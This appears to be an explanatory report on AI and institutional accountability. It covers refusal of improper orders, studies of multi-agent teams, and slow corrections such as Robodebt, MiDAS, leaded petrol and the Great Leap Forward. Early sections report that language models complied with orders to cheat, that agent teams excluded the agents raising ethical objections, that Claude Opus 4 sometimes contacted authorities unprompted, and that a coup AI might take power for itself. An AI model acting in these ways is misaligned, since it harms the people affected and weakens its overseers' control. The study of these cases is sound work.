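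A military force that could operate without people also faces practical obstacles. It would need repairs, fuel and many suppliers, and building it would take years, during which others could object. A LessWrong reader of *AI-enabled coups* added that a plotter would have to trust the AI, because few people would be left to restrain it if it tried to take power for itself. This risk may deter a careful plotter, but it makes a reckless one more dangerous to everyone else. The secret-loyalty route is the hardest to assess, because success would leave little evidence until the systems acted.

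Davidson and his co-authors also see AI as a possible safeguard. A military system that reliably refused to act against a legislature would be a firmer obstacle than soldiers who had to decide on the spot. It would have to refuse under pressure from its commander, and experiments with simpler orders give some idea of how well AI models have done that.

### Instructions to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested both the people who give orders and those who carry them out. In their main task, participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting only sixes earned the most. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

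| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| They chose example reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The research team's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development), gives the last figure as 12 to 16 per cent across the two experiments. The pattern was the same whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to deniability, because a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie.

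The dial resembles the sales targets at Wells Fargo, where managers asked for more products per household and left staff to work out how. Every participant who used the dial was instructing a machine, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the vague instruction. When participants wrote orders in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die task they asked people to cheat about as often as they asked machines.

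Those written orders went to people and to AI models, and both nearly always followed the honest ones. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of the people complied, even though they earned a bonus for obeying. The language model GPT-4 complied in 93 per cent of runs. The researchers then repeated the test with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. People followed 26 per cent of the orders to declare nothing, and GPT-4 followed 61 per cent. If managers gave their dishonest orders to such a model instead of to their staff, about twice as many would be carried out.

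Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also complied with most of these orders. Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings to restrain these three and GPT-4. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, which worked best at the end of the user's instructions. An office that wanted this protection would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and ban it explicitly, and the manager who gave the improper order might be the one writing the bans. GPT-4 was the oldest of the four models and the easiest to restrain, so refusal had not consistently improved with each new release.

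The sums were tiny, and a model might reasonably treat a die game as harmless. The human agents were hired for a short online task and had no career to lose if they refused, so real employees may comply more often. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are unlikely to describe current systems. Researchers at Anthropic have since tested newer models on tasks closer to office work.

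### Teams of AI agents that leave out the objectors

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI agent with a team of agents built from the same model. It used 12 tasks in which the more profitable answer was often the less ethical one. In ten of these, the AI acted as a business consultancy, with problems based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits. In the original case, a lender had done this by discriminating against some borrowers. The other two were programming tasks. In the first, the AI had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and false stories attracted more. In the second, it had to decide, at low cost, which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

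Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than a single agent on the business goals but worse on ethics. The ethics scores for the consultancy work measured how well a proposal fitted the document Anthropic publishes on how its Claude models should behave. Another AI model did most of the scoring, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from teams. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents.

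Single agents refused the whole job more often than teams did, and each refusal got a perfect ethics score. But refusals accounted for only about 22 per cent of the gap. Even with refusals excluded, the teams' proposals were more harmful than the single agents'.

The agents' emails help to explain this. Agents with a broad role, which could see the whole plan, sometimes raised ethical concerns. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, did not reply to those concerns, and then left the objecting agents out of later emails. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore seldom received the objections. In one of the programming runs, an agent proposed a method that maximised false stories. A second agent, which had written a more balanced method, approved it without comment.

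Human organisations do similar things, as the staff who complained at Wells Fargo found. But a person dropped from the correspondence can still call a journalist or a regulator, while the objecting agents could write only to other agents. Changing the team's size and structure made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy, and simply adding a review step did not close the gap.

A newer model did much better in two of the three settings. The table gives the difference between a team and a single agent, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

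| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business goal, Opus 4.1 | Business goal, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the teams were now nearly as ethical as the single agents, but they had also lost most of their commercial advantage, so a buyer who looked only at the business score might prefer the older model. On news recommendations, both the single agent and the team behaved better than before, but the gap between them stayed the same.

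The result doesn't extend to every developer's models. Teams of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about as badly on ethics as a single agent did, and teams of GPT-5-mini struggled even to send emails in the right format. When Shen and colleagues graded these models against OpenAI's published guidelines, they found a gap between teams and single agents in only some scenarios. Their study shows that a well-behaved agent can be part of a badly behaved team, but not how common this is. Anthropic's staff were also testing mainly their own company's models, though this gave them little obvious reason to exaggerate the fault.

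### Whether machine refusal can replace human refusal

Human staff do not set a very high standard for refusing improper orders. Many of Milgram's participants obeyed to the end, and two in five of the human agents in the die task cheated for a small bonus. An AI model has no salary to lose, and an inspector can test it with thousands of improper orders before an office uses it, which nobody can do with a new clerk. If the benefits office's software reliably refused to send a demand without checking the wage dates, it would protect claimants more consistently than twenty clerks who telephoned the employer only when a file looked odd.

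A model might do some of the work of a whistleblower. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote to the authorities or the press if it had evidence of serious fraud, access to email and an instruction to act boldly. Anthropic described this as a risk, because a model can misread incomplete evidence and accuse innocent people. A regulator could still require software to report certain kinds of concern to an outside inspector, who would investigate.

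But an institution can usually change its software more easily than its employees' consciences. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A ministry that wanted fewer objections could choose a compliant model in the same way, rewrite its current model's instructions, or split an improper job into parts that each looked innocent.

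Copies of one model also lack the variety of outlook that Schmitz and Bryson valued in a civil service, so they may all misjudge an improper order in the same way. In the consultancy experiment, copies with different roles did react differently, but those that objected couldn't stop the others.

The software's supplier, rather than the office, could decide what the software refuses to do. This veto could protect citizens from an unlawful order, but it could also let a private company obstruct an elected government's lawful policy. A court or an independent regulator would have a better claim to make these decisions, though it would be slower to update the rules.

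Machines could plausibly become as good as people, or better, at refusing to commit routine wrongs that somebody can describe in advance. They are a poor substitute for people when the order comes from whoever controls the machines, unless someone else controls what they refuse. Yoon could order Colonel Cho's troops into the parliament, but he couldn't retrain the colonel that night, as someone who controls a machine could retrain it to obey.

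## How institutions find and reverse their mistakes, and how long it takes

If nobody inside an institution refuses to do something harmful, people have to find the mistake afterwards and reverse it. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to a cause and contest it. Then an authority has to rule on the complaint, the institution has to stop, and somebody has to repair the damage. The order can vary. A judge may suspend a scheme months before the trial, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices plunge, before anyone knows why. But the process can stall at any stage, and the harm usually continues in the meantime.

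### From injury to complaint

Most injuries never reach a court. The legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat wrote in 1981 that a person must recognise an injury, blame someone for it and ask for a remedy, and that many people drop out at each step. Someone who believes a letter from the benefits office that wrongly demands money, and pays it, has dropped out at the first step. Around the same time, Richard Miller and Sarat analysed a survey of American households about grievances worth at least $1,000. Out of every 1,000 grievances, people complained to the other side about 718, met resistance over 449, and took 103 to a lawyer and 50 to court.

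In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit takes little effort and is hard for managers to ignore, but it gives them little information about what went wrong. Complaints contain more information, but they take time to make and managers can ignore them.

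Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian state railway, which kept giving poor service although lorries were taking its freight. Competition didn't force it to improve because the government covered its losses and the customers who would have complained loudest had already left. He thought loyalty could help, because loyal customers stay long enough to complain. Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. In 1989, the flight of East Germans through Hungary encouraged protests by those who stayed.

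The threat of exit puts even less pressure on a benefits office than on a subsidised railway, because a claimant who gives up saves the office money. Correction then depends on voice, and on whether anyone in authority is listening. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which auditors inspect a sample of an agency's work whether or not anyone has complained, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators wait for citizens, lobby groups or journalists to complain. They thought legislators had good reason to prefer alarms, which take less work and alert them to what voters care about. But alarms don't work for people who don't know they have been harmed, such as many of the customers at Wells Fargo.

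Journalists can turn scattered complaints into one story. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press, because newspapers report hunger early and governments fear the voters. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found some support for this in 2002. After a bad harvest, Indian state governments distributed more food where more people read newspapers.

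Elections let voters remove a government that won't reverse its mistakes, but they come at fixed intervals and cover every issue at once. Voters also reward repair more than prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters favoured presidents who spent money on disaster relief but not those who spent it on preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

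Courts can rule on a single issue and make the government obey, but someone has to bring a case first. Regulators don't have to wait for a claimant, and some can stop a practice themselves, but they can be too close to the industry they oversee. Both are slow partly because they let the accused reply, which protects people from false accusations.

### Why organisations stay on a wrong course

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained why organisations are slow to change. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that work reliably and can account for what they did. Fixed routines, job descriptions and records make this possible, but they also make an organisation hard to change. Competition therefore tends to favour organisations with a lot of inertia.

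Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to grow with age and size, and to be strongest in an organisation's core features, such as its stated goals, lines of authority and main technology. Changing these is risky because a change in one department forces changes in others, and staff have to relearn their work. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested this in 1993 using the histories of about a thousand Finnish newspapers. Newspapers that made a major change were more likely to close soon afterwards, especially if they were old. So managers who persist with a faulty scheme may be acting reasonably for their organisation, though not for the people the scheme harms.

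Hannan and Freeman treated inertia as relative, so that an organisation has too much of it if conditions change faster than it can reorganise. By the same reasoning, a two-year reorganisation might be fast enough for a benefits office with clerks but much too slow for one with software.

### Three slow corrections

None of the harms in this table required a computer. They lasted as long as they did because they were corrected even more slowly than the institutions had caused them.

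| Stage | Leaded petrol, US | Cigarettes, US | Great Leap Forward, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | 1923 | 1880s, with machine-made cigarettes | 1958 |
| People notice | 1924 | 1910s to 1930s | 1958 |
| Strong evidence of the cause | 1960s and 1970s | 1950 | 1958 to 1961 |
| Critics contest it | 1925 | 1954 | July 1959 |
| An authority decides | 1926 in favour, 1973 against | 1964 (Surgeon General), 2006 (federal court) | August 1959 in favour, 1960–61 against |
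| Harm stops | 1996, for road vehicles | Continues at a lower level | 1961–62 |
| Repair | Partial, as lead stays in the soil | $206 billion settlement, 1998 | Grain relief, 1961 |

### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound made car engines run better (Michigan Public, 2021). Within five years, the compound had caused deaths and prompted a ban, an inquiry and a mistaken official decision. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 15 refinery workers in Ohio and New Jersey died of suspected lead poisoning in 1924. According to a chronology in The Nation, New York's Board of Health then banned sales, the federal Bureau of Mines declared the fuel safe, and Yandell Henderson of Yale warned that people would breathe lead dust from exhausts. It also records that Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, withdrew it in 1925 until the Surgeon General, the government's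 chief doctor, could hold a conference.

The Surgeon General's expert committee had about seven months and examined some 250 drivers and garage workers. In 1926 it found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, though it warned that longer exposure might do harm and asked for more research. The companies resumed sales and paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

The early deaths were easy to notice because a few men fell violently ill at one plant. The wider harm was much harder to see because a child who lost a few IQ points had no symptom that a doctor could trace to petrol, and almost everyone breathed the same air. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Our World in Data dates the first clinical studies of the harm to 1969.

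The US Environmental Protection Agency began to phase out lead from gasoline in 1973, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that car makers needed to meet new limits on other pollutants. Manufacturers sued, and an appeals court upheld the rules in 1976. The average level of lead in Americans' blood then fell by more than a third in four years.

Other countries had this evidence but took much longer to act. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, counted 117 countries still using leaded petrol in 2002, when it joined an international campaign against the fuel. All of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped selling it by 2006, so much of the earlier delay was probably avoidable. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, 97 years after the refinery deaths. Even then, more than 167,000 small aircraft in the United States still relied on leaded fuel, according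 to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*.

The United Nations estimates that the phase-out of leaded petrol has prevented more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.44 trillion a year. The savings estimate is less certain because it includes a fall in crime that researchers attribute only partly to the removal of lead.

### Cigarettes

Cigarette manufacturing is an early example of automation speeding up a harm before anyone had measured it. In 1881 James Bonsack patented a machine that made about 120,000 cigarettes in ten hours, as many as forty or fifty skilled workers could roll by hand. Advertising and free cigarettes for soldiers also increased smoking. The average American adult smoked 54 cigarettes in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so doctors in the 1940s were treating people who had started smoking around the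 First World War.

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published one of the first large studies of smoking and lung cancer in 1950. They compared 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals with 649 male patients who had other illnesses. Two of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. An American study that year also linked smoking to lung cancer.

From then on, much of the delay was deliberate. In January 1954 the American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that promised research and claimed there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They then spent decades paying for work that kept the question open. A smoker first sued in 1954, but the companies paid no damages for about forty years, because they outspent the smokers who sued and juries tended to blame people for smoking. Smokers also found it hard to quit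 because nicotine is addictive.

In 1994 a paralegal's copies of a tobacco company's internal papers became public and showed that its executives had long known nicotine was addictive. The leak helped American states win a settlement of about $206 billion in 1998. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public and ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals delayed these until 2017. Correction worked, in that smoking among American adults fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent in 2023, but it came too late for millions of smokers.

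### False grain reports in China

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign, begun in 1958, to industrialise China and overtake Britain within fifteen years. The central government relied on local officials to report their harvests and promoted those who reported large ones. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces how the reports grew. On 8 June 1958, officials in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare. All 22 provinces in the study overstated that year's harvest, by 13 to 308 per cent.

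Leaders in Beijing knew that officials were exaggerating but badly underestimated by how much. In November 1958 a vice-premier allowed for false reports and still guaranteed Mao a harvest of at least 375 million tons. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. Outsiders came much closer. *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962) estimated 210 million tons, when the revised official figure was still 250 million.

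In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao removed him, and the party punished more than three million members in the purge that followed, which gave officials even less reason to report bad news. The government had closed the private grain markets, so there were no rising prices to reveal a shortage, and newspapers printed only successes. Grain output fell by 15 per cent in 1959, but the government took more grain from the villages than the year before and exported a record 4.16 million tons.

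According to Fan and colleagues, Mao learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a district of Henan, on 24 October 1960. He then asked even his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Nationwide relief began in early 1961, by which time about fifteen million people had died.

To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues compared Beijing's decisions about how much grain to take from each province with provincial officials' decisions about how much to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959 at the latest, provincial officials were selling more grain back where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not take less from the worst-affected provinces until 1961. This suggests that provincial officials knew about the famine at least a year before the central government acted.

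But some of the delay was Mao's choice. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) showed that he condemned starvation and deaths from overwork in late 1958 and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause. Yet after Lushan he revived the campaign and increased the pressure.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) put more weight on the inflexible grain quotas, which they estimate explain 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. Fan and colleagues replied that quotas had adjusted when Beijing had accurate information. After floods in 1954, for example, it cut the amount it took from Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons. The two explanations are compatible, because a fixed quota does most harm when nobody dares to report that the harvest has failed.

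### A simple model of harm and delay

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that N cases of harm must occur before anyone reacts, that harm occurs at a rate of h cases a year, and that the remedy then takes T years. The total is:

total harm = N + hT

| | N | h | T | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow institution | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 years | 3,000 |
| Forty times faster, same remedy | 1,000 | 40,000 | 2 years | 81,000 |
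| Forty times faster, and so is the remedy | 1,000 | 40,000 | 18 days | 3,000 |

The slow institution takes a year to reach 1,000 cases, while the faster ones take nine days. Detection speeds up by itself because the same number of complaints arrives sooner, but the rest of the process doesn't, since a court takes as long to hear a case about software as one about clerks. In Australia, the government kept its automated Robodebt scheme running for almost three years after complaints became widespread. Better detection can't solve this alone, because even if AI detected the fault after a single case, the total in the second row would fall only from 81,000 to 80,001.

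The model assumes that people can see each harm as soon as it happens. If a harm takes L years to become visible, as lung cancer does, the institution goes on causing it during that time as well:

total harm = N + h(L + T)

With L = 1, the slow institution causes 4,000 cases. The institution that acts and corrects itself forty times faster now causes 43,000, because faster courts don't make the disease appear sooner. Such delayed harms seem to be the strongest reason to slow an institution down, or to test what it does before it acts on a large scale.

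Some harms also grow while people argue about them. A false debt on one government register, for example, may spread to credit agencies and then to landlords and employers. If the rate of harm starts at h when someone detects it and then grows continuously at a rate g, the harm after detection is:

harm after detection = h(e^(gT) − 1) / g

Suppose again that h is 1,000 a year and the remedy takes two years. If the rate doubles every 12 months, g is about 0.69 and the harm is about 4,300 cases. If it doubles every 3 months, g is about 2.77 and the harm is about 92,000 cases, roughly 21 times as many. Half of these occur in the last three months, so a remedy that arrived three months earlier would prevent them. To bring the total back to 4,300, the remedy would have to arrive in about 11 months. Few harms keep growing at this pace for long, because the number of people they can affect is limited.

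### Corrections that go too far

A strong correction can do harm if it relies on old information. Suppose the benefits office pays each claimant $100 a month too much. Every month it adjusts its payments by the full error shown in its latest figures, which are always a month old. The table compares the resulting error with the error if the office corrects only a quarter of the reported amount each time.

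| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with full correction ($) | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Error with quarter correction ($) | 100 | 75 | 50 | 31 | 19 | 11 | 6 |

With full correction, payments reach the right amount after one month. But the office's next figures still show the old overpayment, so it cuts payments again, leaving claimants $100 short. The error then swings between overpayment and underpayment indefinitely. The smaller correction takes longer to reach the right amount but doesn't overshoot.

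In 1959, China's central government reduced the land sown with grain from 128 to 116 million hectares because its figures showed a huge surplus from the previous harvest. The surplus had never existed, and output was already falling.

Acting more often doesn't solve the problem if the information arrives no sooner. If the office adjusted its payments every week using four-week-old figures, correcting more than about 35 per cent of the reported error each time would make the swings grow. An office that automates its adjustments but not its measurements therefore has to make each adjustment smaller.

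## Government agencies that automated their decisions

Government agencies can do harm by using figures that are too coarse or too old. Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used yearly pay totals to check fortnightly welfare payments between 2015 and 2019, and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Bad rules, which officials sometimes applied by hand, caused much of the harm in Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS system and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, although people often cite all three as proof that automation makes governments dangerous.

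### How averaging created debts

Australia pays unemployment benefit every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight, but employers gave the tax office only a yearly total of each worker's pay. The Department of Human Services spread this total evenly over 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked for an explanation, and if none came it demanded repayment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes this method.

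Take a woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefit from January to June. She truthfully reported no income while she was claiming. At the rates for a single adult in late 2016, averaging would have changed her record like this:

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Pay she received | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $528.70 |
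| Pay according to averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | not claimed | $6.10 |

The department would have concluded that it had overpaid her by $522.60 in each of 13 fortnights, or $6,793.80 in total. Although she owed nothing, a 10 per cent recovery fee would have brought the claimed debt to about $7,470, more than all the benefit she had received.

In practice the department spread pay over the employment dates the employer had given, so correct dates would have saved her. But employers' dates were sometimes wrong. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, described one such case in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). A woman had left her job in November 2010, but her tax record showed her working there until the following June. The department demanded $5,874.53 from her, then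 later reduced the debt to zero. Correct dates didn't help people whose pay varied within a job, such as a casual security guard who claimed benefit only when he had no shifts. The department told him he owed $3,777.43, but he owed nothing.

Averaging is accurate for someone with steady pay and sometimes errs in the recipient's favour, but the department had reason to distrust it. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the later public inquiry. The summary doesn't give the size or direction of the differences.

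### The checks that Human Services removed

Before Robodebt, comparing welfare and tax records revealed about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, because each investigation took a lot of work. An officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if these were missing or incomplete, used legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every other way of finding the real figures.

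In early 2015 the department proposed to review every discrepancy since 2010. It planned about 783,000 interventions for the financial year 2016–17, almost forty times the previous number, though it never came close to that many. To make this affordable, it stopped writing to employers and left recipients to find the evidence. It introduced the change in two stages, first with staff and then with software.

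| | Before July 2015 | Interim stage, from July 2015 | Online system, from July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 a year | 100,000 | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Requests to employers | Yes, if payslips were missing | No | No |
| Use of averaging | Last resort | When the recipient's answer was missing or incomplete | When the recipient's answer was missing or incomplete |
| Who calculated the debt | Officer | Officer | Software, with staff for some exceptions |
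| How recipients responded | To an officer | To an officer, by telephone | Mostly online |

Many recipients couldn't supply the records the department wanted. The tax office tells people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, but some of the discrepancies were six years old, and some of the employers had closed. Until 20 January 2017 the first letter didn't include the telephone number of the team that handled these cases. Some letters went to old addresses, and a few people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

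In an earlier pilot, in 2015, about 60 per cent of participants didn't respond, far more than the department had assumed. Since failing to respond led to averaging, the department could have foreseen that averaging would become routine. Officials drafted a report on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it.

### From the first complaints to the halt

| Date | Event |
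|---|---|
| 2014 | A government lawyer advises that averaging may not comply with the law |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme from a proposal that doesn't mention averaging |
| September to October 2016 | The full online system starts, and the first complaints reach the Ombudsman |
| January to February 2017 | Human Services pauses the system, changes it and restores a manual step |
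| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is not enough evidence of a debt |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman publishes his first report |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that parts of the averaging process break the law |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averaging alone |
| 2020 | The prime minister apologises, and the government settles a class action |
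| July 2023 | A Royal Commission publishes its report |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay victims a further $475 million |

People noticed the harm quickly. The Ombudsman received 241 complaints about the system between November 2016 and January 2017, and newspapers were covering it widely by the new year. Automation probably helped people notice, as the model of harm and delay predicts, because the interim stage had used the same method for a year without a comparable outcry. One advantage of the interim stage was that staff saw the files. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, but the department did not act on her warnings.

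The scheme then continued for almost three years. The tribunal's ruling of March 2017 applied only to the one claimant. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher body, but the department didn't appeal and kept averaging everyone else's income.

Glenn's report of April 2017 helped the scheme more than it hindered it. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The software did calculate correctly from that information, but the debts were wrong because of the information it lacked. Glenn warned that incomplete information could affect the amount, and he recommended that letters explain averaging and that the department test a large sample of debts. He also rejected newspaper claims of a 20 per cent error rate. That figure was the share of people contacted who had no debt, and it was about the same as under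 the manual process. It did not measure how many of the other 80 per cent had a correct debt.

The Ombudsman's report did not settle whether averaging was lawful. It printed a letter from the head of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, saying that the scheme met legal requirements. Both departments later cited the report to defend the scheme. Yet lawyers at Social Services had written advice in 2014 that doubted whether averaging was lawful. The department's officials didn't mention this advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. When they finally handed it over, they falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since then.

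*Chapter 1* of the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's report on the Ombudsman's powers notes that he could have compelled the departments to produce documents but only asked for them. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services while the departments prepared the cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated, and referred no one for prosecution because the admissible evidence was too weak.

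In April 2019, seven months before the halt, a second Ombudsman's report again examined how the system worked, not whether it was lawful. The report, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019), found that the share of debts the department reduced or cancelled after people contacted it had fallen from about 16 to 8 per cent. This figure left out wrong debts that nobody contested, so the fall did not necessarily mean progress. The letters still did not clearly explain how averaging could affect a debt.

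The Royal Commission concluded that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good", The Canberra Times reported, because the scheme's supporters could use it to deflect criticism. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the report, quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes on four oversight bodies that failed to hinder the scheme: the Ombudsman, the information commissioner, the office that coordinates government legal work, and the tribunal. The tribunal perhaps deserves less blame, since some of its members had ruled correctly but could not order the department to stop.

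Groves (2025) credits a class action with ending the scheme. Two women had also brought individual cases earlier in 2019, which forced the government to defend averaging before a judge. The government conceded one case, and in November the Federal Court declared the debt in that case unlawful.

By then the government had wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The judge who approved the first settlement counted about 433,000 people with unlawful debts, a higher figure because some had never paid. That settlement was worth about $1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with only $112 million in compensation. Several people died by suicide after receiving demands, and by July 2017 the responsible minister knew that at least two families had named the scheme as a factor.

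### How much of Robodebt was due to automation?

The mistake predated the software. Human Services stopped asking employers for records in July 2015, and its officers applied the new method by hand for the next year. Dropping this check alone raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to 100,000.

However, the plan to automate probably shaped the mistake. The interim stage followed the procedure the department was designing for the software. The software would need a pay figure for every fortnight, which the tax data couldn't provide, and averaging produced one without a phone call or a letter to an employer. So an institution preparing to automate may drop slow manual checks and cause harm before the software is in use.

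The software then increased the pace. By Manthorpe's figures, the department completed 136,722 reviews that ended in a debt between July 2016 and January 2017. That is about 19,500 a month, nearly as many cases as staff had once investigated in a year. The interim stage had produced some 6,000 a month, assuming about three-quarters of its cases ended in a debt, roughly as in the pilot. On this rough estimate, automation tripled the pace.

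Glenn noted that everyone who responded during the interim stage had spoken to an officer, who could listen to their explanation and enter the right figures. The online system removed that conversation, and a person who agreed that the yearly total was correct could accept it without realising that the system would then average it. The interim cases were also riskier on the whole, so the full system probably reached more people who owed nothing.

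The scheme continued after the department brought staff back. From February 2017 the department required a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging, and it later hired temporary workers to answer calls. Over the next 21 months it completed another 253,394 reviews that ended in a debt, almost two-thirds of the total since July 2016. The monthly number of these reviews fell by only about 40 per cent. Not all of the debts relied on averaging, but the officers were still applying the same unlawful rule.

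Australian officials also broke the income rules without Robodebt's software, and for much longer. From at least 2003 until 2020, they unlawfully divided people's pay evenly between the days it covered when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights. The errors were probably much smaller than Robodebt's, and Parliament made the practice lawful retrospectively in 2025. Robodebt attracted attention much sooner. Automation seems to have made it several times larger, but officials who concealed legal advice did more to prolong it.

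### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, the Unemployment Insurance Agency in the US state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' statements with employers' records to detect fraud. If the two differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within about ten days, the system could record the case as fraud and demand payment without a staff member looking at it.

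MiDAS also sometimes made Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale, by spreading a person's pay evenly over three months, so that someone who stopped work halfway through seemed to have worked while claiming. The consequences were harsher because state law set the penalty for fraud at up to four times the overpayment. Someone the system wrongly accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest, which the agency could take from wages and tax refunds.

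The best-known statistic about MiDAS, an error rate of 93 per cent, comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made with no human involvement. The agency announced in December 2016 that 20,965 of them were wrong. The rate doesn't cover ordinary benefit decisions, fraud findings in which staff had taken part, or automated findings that the agency had not yet reviewed. A larger review in 2017 gave these results:

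| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Counts of the wrongly accused therefore range from about 20,000, in the first review, to about 44,000, the total in the table. The figure of 40,000 in some reports may be this total rounded, or the number of cases the software decided alone, whether rightly or wrongly. All these figures count findings, and one person could have several. Some claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud had still been overpaid through an honest mistake, so they may have owed money.

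The table is unusually direct evidence of the value of staff, because the agency was enforcing the same law in both groups. Findings made with staff were wrong about half as often as those made without them. But the agency didn't divide the cases at random, and staff may have received those with better evidence of fraud. Even with staff, 44 per cent of findings were wrong, so review by an employee gave weak protection when the accusation had come from the software.

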